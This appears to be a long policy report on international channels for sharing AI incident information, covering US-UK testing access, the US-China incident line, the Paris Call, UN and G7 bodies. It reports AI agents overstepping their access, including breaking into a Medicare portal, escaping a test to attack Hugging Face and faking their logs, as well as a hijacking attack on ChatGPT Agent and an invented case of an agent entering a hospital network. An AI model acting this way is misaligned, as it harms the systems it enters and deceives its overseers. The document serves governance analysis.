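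They also understate what Washington can do, because other parts of the US government have relevant expertise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine offices and departments that could contribute, including the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on releases. It also mentions a June 2026 executive order that began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities. An ally with an urgent question about an American model therefore has several offices it could ask. CAISI may be the obvious partner for a foreign institute, but the evidence could be in a classified evaluation held by another part of the government.

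Even a well-funded institute needs the developer's permission to access an unreleased model, and the agreements that provide it are voluntary. In May, the British defence think tank RUSI brought together about 40 experts to discuss outside evaluators' access to models. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes current arrangements as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies. The network's first exercise did not face this difficulty because it used Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published for anyone to download.

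OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf, helped CAISI find two vulnerabilities. CAISI got an early look at the product and later attacked the released version. Its team at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The complete attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in.

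CAISI rightly took these findings to OpenAI first, because OpenAI could repair the product for all users at once. Allied governments would need the details if they suspected that someone had already used the flaw against them, or if the same technique worked on agents from other companies.

The British institute can lose access to new models quickly. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cited Politico. An unnamed American official said the US government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and claimed that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said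 was available only to certain American organisations.

The American argument has some logic, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software can find them in a government's own computers, and officials want to repair those first. But Britain probably runs much of the same software, and its defenders can't use the model to look for the same flaws during an exclusive American review. The institute hadn't lost all access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. That doesn't contradict the official's claim if the American tests came first.

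The 2024 memorandum offered no protection because the Commerce Department had negotiated it and the request came from another part of the government. In the same month, while Britain's civilian testers waited for a model, the two countries announced a new partnership on AI in defence. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* presented it as a way to protect critical infrastructure and detect threats.

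The US government dropped the request within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again give Britain early access. Later coverage showed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other models. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, sounded confident but cautious, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

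That caution seems justified. Britain has the best-funded institute, a memorandum with the American one and membership of Five Eyes, but still depended on a decision in which it had no vote. Other allies have less to offer in return. Australia's security agencies were among those shut out when the US government temporarily barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US Congress, has called that a mistake and wants Australia to have priority access, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors welcomed her remarks, though he understood why American companies and officials were careful with such powerful tools.

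### How small the circle should be

The United States and Britain are the obvious core of any closer arrangement. Most leading Western AI developers are American, Britain has the people to test their models, and the two governments already trust each other with secrets. Keeping the group small also limits the risk of leaks, which matters because a detailed report of a working jailbreak is close to a set of instructions for using it.

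A channel between only the United States and Britain would not reach the other countries where many incidents happen. OpenAI's agents, for example, entered a government portal in Australia and took over a wiki in Germany. A Five Eyes channel would include Australia but not Germany, which takes part in the institutes' network only through the European Union. The number of cases is also growing. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents exceeded acceptable bounds, according to an Axios report summarised in Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Most of these may never have affected an outsider, but the organisations that OpenAI has notified are spread around the world.

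*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) argues more broadly against governance by small groups. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, points to aviation, where governments created a single UN agency in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules, and accident rates later fell dramatically. She counts the institutes' network among the most tangible results of the international AI summits and wants to link it with the UN's scientific panel. The aviation comparison fits incidents better than jailbreaks, because a report on a jailbreak can show readers how to repeat it, while an accident report rarely shows anyone how to crash an aircraft.

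Governments could therefore share different information with different groups. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, has proposed three overlapping circles of international cooperation on frontier AI, as part of an agenda for giving democracies an advantage. A similar division would make sense for threat information, although who receives a message would depend more on its contents than on the recipient's alliances. To close its portal, Services Australia needed the address of the affected page, the time of the break-in and an account of how the agent had got in. None of that would have helped anyone attack OpenAI's models, so a country wouldn't need to be a close ally to receive it. The case for secrecy is much stronger for an unreleased model's test results or a method that defeats its safeguards.

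Sharing with more governments wouldn't have solved Australia's problem, however. Australia already belonged to Five Eyes and the institutes' network, but neither the American nor the British government seems to have warned it about the Medicare breach, presumably because OpenAI hadn't told them.

Several countries outside the core have begun looking for alternatives to waiting for Washington. In April Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said her country would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Many governments had asked about the British institute's work after it tested Claude Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Yet Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) noted that Britain didn't sign a joint call for controls on frontier models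 made by 20 countries and the EU in the autumn.

Germany plans its own AI security institute. In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm argues that such institutes should secure access to American frontier models for their governments, because relying on weaker European ones will soon become untenable. Many Europeans are uneasy about depending on American models. In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Giambertoni (2026) calls their scepticism "neither irrational nor hostile". The episode over Mythos 5.1 must have added to it.

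Around the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered to share the British institute's expertise with other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This could help a government that can't afford its own testers. British staff could teach their methods to colleagues in Nairobi or Berlin and, if a developer agreed, show them results. They couldn't let those colleagues test an unreleased model without permission from the developer and, judging by what happened in September, perhaps from the White House.

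## The incident channel between the United States and China

China belongs to neither Five Eyes nor the institutes' network, although its AI developers are the main rivals of the American ones. If an AI agent from an American company breaks into a Chinese system, or the reverse, the two governments can't use the arrangements that allies have. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By early December they hadn't said publicly what information they would share through it, and there was no clear sign that it had opened.

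### From New York to Shenzhen

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to South China Morning Post (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua wrote only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

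The next day it was unclear whether China had accepted. Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed to open an "incident line", according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网). But Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, wrote that Beijing hadn't said whether it would accept. Bessent probably announced the agreement a few days early, because both governments confirmed the plan that week.

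On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI and placed it under the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A day later the White House published a fact sheet on the Washington summit, announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. It also announced an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry called the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

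Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He described a direct channel for either side to promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that he warned in the same speech that the two countries' interests wouldn't always coincide.

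Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

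| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Testing before release | Expected topic, according to Bessent | Not listed in the public summary |
| Military AI, after Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions | No specific limits; AI in general should stay under human control |
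| International rules | Trump opposes "globalist regulation" | The UN should be the main channel |

Bessent's account and the Chinese foreign ministry's agree on the channel and differ most on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding on human control doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account doesn't contradict Bessent's, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that it names no limits on military systems. The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

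An earlier agreement, made by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, was narrower and easier to understand: humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, but without a written text it's hard to say what either military would have to do differently.

Trump's own position is also unclear. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he said the United States wouldn't permit "globalist regulation" of super intelligence. He then announced "joint guardrails" with China and told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety rules, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). He may see no contradiction between opposing international rules and making a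 deal with Xi. China, by contrast, presents the bilateral dialogue as an addition to the UN's work, judging by its foreign ministry's remarks in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Whether the channel is working

On 10 November Bessent described the channel as one the two countries were still establishing. Its details were still unsettled nine days later, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Neither government is known to have announced since then that the channel has opened, or to have sent a warning through it.

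It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade talks, but it named no official as its source for the date. When a bilateral working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the Chinese Commerce Ministry described the meeting the following day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. A similar statement about the AI dialogue would confirm that it took place. The White House could also argue that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was the promised exchange.

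The September announcement gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would qualify or what information the two sides would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found much the same gaps. On 17 November the public still didn't know:

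- **The threshold.** Bessent had spoken of incidents that could affect national security and, later, of "serious" ones. Neither description tells an official whether to report an agent that copies files from a government website without harming anyone.
- **The staff.** Bessent and He lead the talks, but no one had said which offices would send and receive warnings. A finance ministry would be an odd place to interpret an AI agent's logs at three in the morning.
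- **The deadline.** Warnings should be prompt, but there was no published number of hours or days.
- **The recipient's part.** Nothing indicated whether the recipient must acknowledge a warning, investigate it, keep it secret or hold back from retaliating in the meantime.

The governments may have settled some of these points in private. They could reasonably keep the telephone numbers secret, but companies and hospitals would need to know the threshold to recognise an incident that belongs in the channel.

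### Who should warn whom, and about what

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US state broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shut down by an accidental AI-driven cyberattack.

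The choice of trigger would greatly affect how often officials used the channel. If the Medicare break-in had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's test but probably failed Chan's, because it apparently harmed no patients. Chan's test would keep the channel free for emergencies, but officials might use it so rarely that they had little practice when an emergency came. Triolo's would give them plenty of practice but could overwhelm them with notifications, judging by the number of organisations that OpenAI alone has had to notify.

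Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should hear quickly of any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Her proposal is compatible with Triolo's lower trigger, because technical staff could exchange routine notices and only the gravest cases would go to the presidents. Triolo suggested placing such staff in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

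Bessent has mentioned wider topics for the dialogue, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. A terrorist group that used a model to plan a biological attack would threaten both countries, but telling the other side about it would be harder to arrange because it would mean revealing intelligence as well as a company's mistake.

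Triolo also pointed out that each government must first get reports from its own companies. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, centred their argument in the Slovenian newspaper Delo on this point. The United States has no general federal reporting law. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides supervision among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and other agencies. Many of the Chinese experts best able to assess a model work in private institutes, which can't demand a company's internal logs. Lee and Hedlin therefore want each government to fix its domestic arrangements, whatever the other does.

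Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship between the two countries could accommodate. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to avoid commitments that might slow it down. McGuire still saw value in talking, to understand the risks and build confidence. The Shenzhen meeting mostly supports his doubts about further progress, since it added an unwritten understanding on military AI but no published rules for the channel.

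### What the hotline of 1963 did

The obvious precedent is the Moscow–Washington hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, official messages between the two capitals could take many hours to encode, transmit and translate. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened at the end of August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones. Written messages gave translators time to get the wording right and leaders time to think before they answered.

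The agreement required each government to keep its end of the line working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. It didn't require either government to send a message about any particular event. A separate agreement in 1971 created a duty to report nuclear accidents. The 2026 statements are more like the first agreement than the second, because they promise a line but contain no published duty to use it in defined cases.

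The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, the US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

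In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche pointed to Cold War contacts of this kind as a model for AI. According to EconoTimes, he argued that Washington and Beijing still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical accident could therefore look like an attack.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Johnson knew about the aircraft because his own navy had sent them, but an American president may not know about an AI agent until a company reports it, and the company may not have noticed the agent either.

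The origin of an AI incident can also be uncertain. Soviet radar could follow aircraft from an American carrier, but an AI agent may act through rented servers in several countries. Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it. If a model's weights are public, the person running it may have no connection with its developer or the country where it was made.

Finally, Johnson's message revealed almost nothing about American military strength, because Moscow already knew that the navy had aircraft. But a notice about an unreleased model could reveal that the model finds flaws no other model can. If the notice also described the flaw, the recipient's hackers could try to exploit it in other targets before anyone had repaired it. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Chan suggested starting with limited technical exchanges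 that leave out sensitive details.

### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent and asks it how long patients in Chengdu wait for surgery. The published figures aren't detailed enough. At one in the morning in Chengdu, the agent uses an exposed password to get into a hospital's network and starts copying the appointments database. It sends so many requests that the booking and laboratory systems freeze. Doctors postpone operations, and ambulances take patients elsewhere. The case is invented, but the agent's goal is much like that of the agent in the Medicare portal.

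Without a notice, the hospital's security staff see thousands of commands from servers rented in Singapore. Nobody demands a ransom, so an ordinary criminal seems less likely. An investigator in Beijing traces the rental to an American account and wonders whether a US agency is practising for a war. The company hasn't told American officials anything, so they truthfully deny it. Chinese officials have little reason to believe the denial. If they respond by breaking into hospital networks in the United States to see what they can find, Washington may take that for an unprovoked attack.

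With a working channel, the company's monitoring system flags the test within an hour, and staff stop it. The company informs the American office on duty, which needs the authority to send a warning before anyone knows everything that happened. The first message can be short. It gives the times of the intrusion and the server addresses, and states that nobody ordered the intrusion and that the company has stopped the agent. It also lists any known changes to the hospital's systems and names a technician who can answer questions.

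The Chinese office forwards these details to the hospital, where staff compare them with their own records. A match shows that the sender knows about the intrusion but doesn't prove it was an accident. The explanation becomes more believable if the commands stopped when the message said they did and the technician helps restore the laboratory system. Beijing can then demand an apology and compensation without preparing for further attacks.

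A good outcome depends heavily on speed. Even the 48 hours that OpenAI took to warn New South Wales would be a long time for a hospital with frozen systems. EconoTimes describes Bessent's version of the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. The victim will often notice an incident first, so the channel should also let the victim's government ask whether the other country's models are involved. A question from Beijing could lead American companies to search records they hadn't thought to check.

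Reversing the countries makes the case harder. A criminal in a third country might download a Chinese model and use it to run an agent that disrupts a hospital in Ohio. As Lee and Hedlin note, once developers publish a model's weights, they have much less insight into how people use and change it. Beijing might honestly answer that it had no logs, no suspect and no means of stopping the agent. That answer would still help if American officials believed it, because they could focus on the person running the model.

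### Whether it would prevent a crisis

The channel could help even if it carried very little technical information. In the hospital case, the first few hours are dangerous because investigators must guess at intent, and a short message gives them another explanation to test. Triolo expects that such a channel could remain useful when tensions are high. Regular use would also show officials which counterparts answer promptly and which give accurate information.

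There are also good reasons to be sceptical. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement. A promise with no published threshold commits each government to little, and each can claim to have kept it even if it says nothing.

A government could also use the channel to deceive. It might attack a hospital deliberately, report the attack as an accident, and gain a day in which the other side holds back. The agent's logs wouldn't always expose the lie. Agents can also fake their logs, as happened in the Hugging Face breach, so even an honest government could pass on false evidence. The recipient should therefore keep defending its systems while it checks the notice. A government that lied would find it harder to convince others when it later reported a real accident.

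Silence is a harder problem because, once the channel exists, Beijing may assume that it would have been warned of an accident and that an unreported intrusion must be deliberate. But the company may not have found the intrusion. The two governments could reduce this danger by telling each other how much their companies monitor and how long detection usually takes. Neither is known to have done so.

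Bessent's public remarks won't have made Chinese officials more willing to admit mistakes. According to Frudd, he said on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. Taken literally, that is false, because OpenAI's models carried out the attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. He may have meant only attacks that people order. Even so, a Chinese official who read the remark could expect Washington to use an admitted accident as further evidence that Chinese models are dangerous.

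### The chip restrictions of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The interim rule increases scrutiny of exports to several countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips and servers, which they could previously rent in data centres abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent was therefore negotiating the incident channel while his department was restricting China's access to computing power.

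Washington had kept chip controls out of its September proposal, presumably so that a dispute over chips wouldn't block an agreement on accidents. The two issues have stayed separate so far. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, but Xi still met Trump and called for more communication on AI safety, and the agriculture group met a week later. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still see the new curbs as one of several tests of the détente. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks and is led by the same two officials who negotiate tariffs, so if Beijing suspended those talks in protest, it might suspend the AI dialogue too.

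The rule could also discourage Chinese companies from reporting some incidents. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from a rented server in Malaysia, the developer would have to identify the server in its warning so that victims could recognise the traffic. That would also show American officials where the developer was getting its computing power, and perhaps that somebody had broken the rule. Unless Washington promised not to use incident reports to enforce its chip controls, the developer would have a strong reason not to report the escape.

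## International bodies and joint declarations

An incident channel between the United States and China would serve two of the United Nations' 193 member states. Governments have set up or proposed many wider forums, but most produce principles, reports or standards. The main exception is a UN directory of national contacts, which officials in more than 100 countries can use to reach each other about cyber incidents. Its designers didn't have AI agents in mind, and governments haven't yet built anything similar for AI.

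### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, chaired a meeting on AI with about 50 participants, many of them on video. Governments and companies then signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Treasury Secretary Bessent took part, a day before his New York speech about the channel with China, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

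It is not entirely clear which governments signed, because the two official lists differ. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch foreign ministry's list, published a day later in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

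The Dutch list may be newer, since the declaration is open to new signatories. But the ministry may instead have copied a list of participants. Apart from the host, the governments it names are exactly those whose heads of state or government took part, judging by the French communiqué as reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Japan probably did sign, since Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts it among the endorsers. Britain's signature is more doubtful, because UK Government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Prime Minister Burnham joined the call and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise, but doesn't mention signing.

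Australia and Germany are on neither list, although OpenAI's agents had caused incidents in both.

The signatories' specific promises on incidents are weaker than their general ones. In general terms, policymakers, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". On serious incidents, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what its scope could be.

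The range of events is at least broad, including serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. It would therefore cover some near misses and the Hugging Face breach, which fell below California's reporting threshold. Information could pass from companies to governments, between governments or between companies. But the signatories set no deadline and named no office to receive reports. After the Medicare break-in, OpenAI could have argued that a month of fact-finding was "timely", or that an incident whose impact Services Australia rated "low" wasn't serious.

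The signatories went further on evaluation, agreeing to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository could hold benchmarking tools, stress test results, and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model to test it). A shared format would make results easier to compare between countries, which the AI security institutes had found difficult in their joint exercises. However, the signatories did not name anyone to run the repository or to decide which findings are too sensitive for it.

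Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluators "where appropriate". That qualification leaves access to unreleased models about as voluntary as before. A more useful promise is to install mechanisms that can shut a model down during training and internal use, because the agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases were running on models still under test. This promise covers only operations the developer controls, so it excludes copies of a model whose weights are public. The signatories acknowledged the risk that people will strip the safeguards from such models, but proposed no specific remedy.

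Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which employees could use to report incidents that a company was keeping quiet about. The declaration leaves open whether an engineer in San Francisco could report to the government of the country where the harm occurred.

The copies of the declaration also differ on verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the areas that urgently need results, along with transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian copy leaves it out. In both versions, the signatories gave nobody the job of checking whether they keep their commitments, and Libnanews (2026) noted that the French communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions.

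CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without people to follow it up. The criticism is fair, but a voluntary declaration can still produce simple things, such as a list of whom OpenAI should call, which can be drawn up without the power to fine the company.

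Macron was more confident in a post on X, claiming commitments "from everyone" on better sharing of alerts, according to the translation in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The French presidency also called the declaration the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color. That is an exaggeration, because the declaration itself refers to the safety commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Google, Meta and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai were among those companies, but they are not on the Paris lists.

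### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to summarise the evidence on AI in regular reports, without prescribing policy. Its 40 members serve as individual experts, not as representatives of their governments. The panel counted the escape of OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face among the clearest signs so far of how people might lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

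That assessment seems reasonable, since the agents had left a closed test, coordinated an attack and faked parts of their logs. But the panel has no power to demand a developer's records, so it depends largely on what companies and their chosen investigators publish. Its judgement comes far too late to help anyone fix a security flaw in a server, but it can help a government that has no testers of its own decide how seriously to take such events.

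The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the panel's political counterpart and is open to all member states. The UN scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in May 2027. The General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, which Biometric Update describes as a way to build political support for the May session. Governments can use these meetings to compare positions and prepare agreements, but they don't receive incident reports there, and the sessions are too far apart to help a government respond to an active intrusion.

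The Security Council can meet at short notice, and it discussed AI on 23 September. Sam Altman told its members that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". A government could take a serious incident to the Council, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Diplomats would also still need technical staff to tell them what an AI agent had done.

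On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Twenty-two leaders signed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore, but the United States and China didn't. The signatories want governments to share reports of serious incidents and to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross dangerous thresholds.

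Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He cited the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations.

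A convention could make voluntary warnings mandatory, but it would take a long time. The UN decided to negotiate a cybercrime convention in December 2019 and adopted it five years later, with slow ratification still to follow. Comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting, which Balakrishnan suggested as starting points, don't have to wait for a treaty. Biometric Update also notes that negotiators would have to settle whether one country would accept another's evaluation of a model and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers.

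The ITU is already working on the narrower problem of identity for people and AI agents. In July it launched a group on the subject with the backing of 54 governments. The group's specifications will be used in standards on how to authenticate an agent, what records it must leave and how an operator can suspend it. Such records would have helped Hugging Face find out whose agents had attacked it. But an agent that escapes a test might not carry the right identification, and the ITU can't make developers adopt a standard.

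### The directory of cyber contacts

The UN opened its directory of national contacts for cyber incidents in May 2024. A country that joins can name a diplomatic contact, a technical one or both, and the UN secretariat keeps the list and tests whether the contacts respond. The secretariat helps the right people find each other but doesn't investigate or judge incidents.

Suppose a hospital in Ghana finds an intruder making thousands of requests with no obvious aim, and its technicians trace some of the traffic to a server in the United States. If both countries have named contacts, Ghana's technical contact could send the American one the times and addresses and ask whether an AI company recognises them. If the matter became tense, the diplomatic contact could make the same request through the foreign ministry. Ghana would not need an alliance with the United States or a seat in the institutes'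 network to use either contact.

In 2021, a UN expert group that included Americans, Chinese and Russians said that a state receiving such a notice should acknowledge it and make reasonable efforts to help establish the facts. Acknowledging the notice doesn't mean accepting the sender's account. This is useful for AI incidents because the receiving government may never have heard of the agent but can still reply at once without admitting anything.

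The directory has several weaknesses. Joining and answering messages are both voluntary. The contact may be a cybersecurity official who has never dealt with an AI developer and doesn't know whom to ask at one. Companies can't send messages through the directory, so a developer that discovers its agent in a foreign system must either tell its own government or find the victim directly. OpenAI did the latter in the Medicare case, with slow results.

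Governments could correct much of this without a new institution. Each could add an AI specialist to its entry in the directory and give the main developers in its territory a number to call. The Paris signatories have already said that rapid alerts should build on existing cybersecurity arrangements, and the directory has the widest membership of these.

### The G7 and the Hiroshima reports

The G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Canada, with the European Union) started the Hiroshima process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, one of which is to share information responsibly and report incidents.

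Companies show how they follow the code by filling in an OECD questionnaire about how they identify risks, protect their systems, govern their models and handle incidents. The OECD published the first 20 reports in April 2025, including ones from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and readers can compare the answers side by side.

These reports describe procedures, so a government can't learn from them that an agent has entered its network. The OECD doesn't check them against company records. OpenAI completed its report more than a year before the Medicare break-in, yet Jason Kwon told Australian lawmakers in October 2026 that the company was still trying to devise a standard for notifying others. The questionnaire would be more informative if companies had to state how many incidents they had found, how long detection took and how quickly they told those affected.

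The G7 can also bring leaders together quickly, but that hasn't made them act together. At the Évian summit in June 2026, Macron urged wealthy democracies to cooperate on advanced AI, and Altman called for an "international forum" in which countries could draw up safeguards, as SecurityWeek reported. A week earlier, Washington had barred foreign nationals, including citizens of other G7 countries, from using Anthropic's two newest models, after concern about a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update.

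### China's proposed organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and China suggested the city as its headquarters. China wants the organization to help countries coordinate their rules and technical standards and help poorer countries benefit from AI. At the same time, China published an action plan for global AI governance that calls for sharing information about AI threats and developing emergency responses to them.

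That call could be important because China's developers don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum and its government isn't part of the institutes' network. An organisation that received warnings from Chinese companies would have information that no Western forum has. But the plan doesn't specify which incidents members would have to report, who would receive the reports or how quickly, so the proposed organisation has no channel for urgent warnings.

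The United States seems unlikely to join. Three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration promised in its AI Action Plan to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Without the United States, the organisation might still give developing countries a say in standards, but it would receive little information about the American models behind the known incidents of 2026.

### Wide or narrow membership

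The most practical reason for wide membership is that incidents can happen anywhere. OpenAI's agents didn't choose targets based on countries' alliances, and a country with no AI developer still has hospitals and government websites that an incident could affect. Parliamentarians for Global Action, the network behind the legislators' declaration, also argues that wide membership is fairer, because such countries are building AI into public services with no say over how companies design or release the models. They are also less likely to follow rules that others wrote for them. Developing countries do take part when they can. According to Biometric Update, 29 of the 42 national delegations at a June meeting of the ITU's security standards group came from World Bank client countries.

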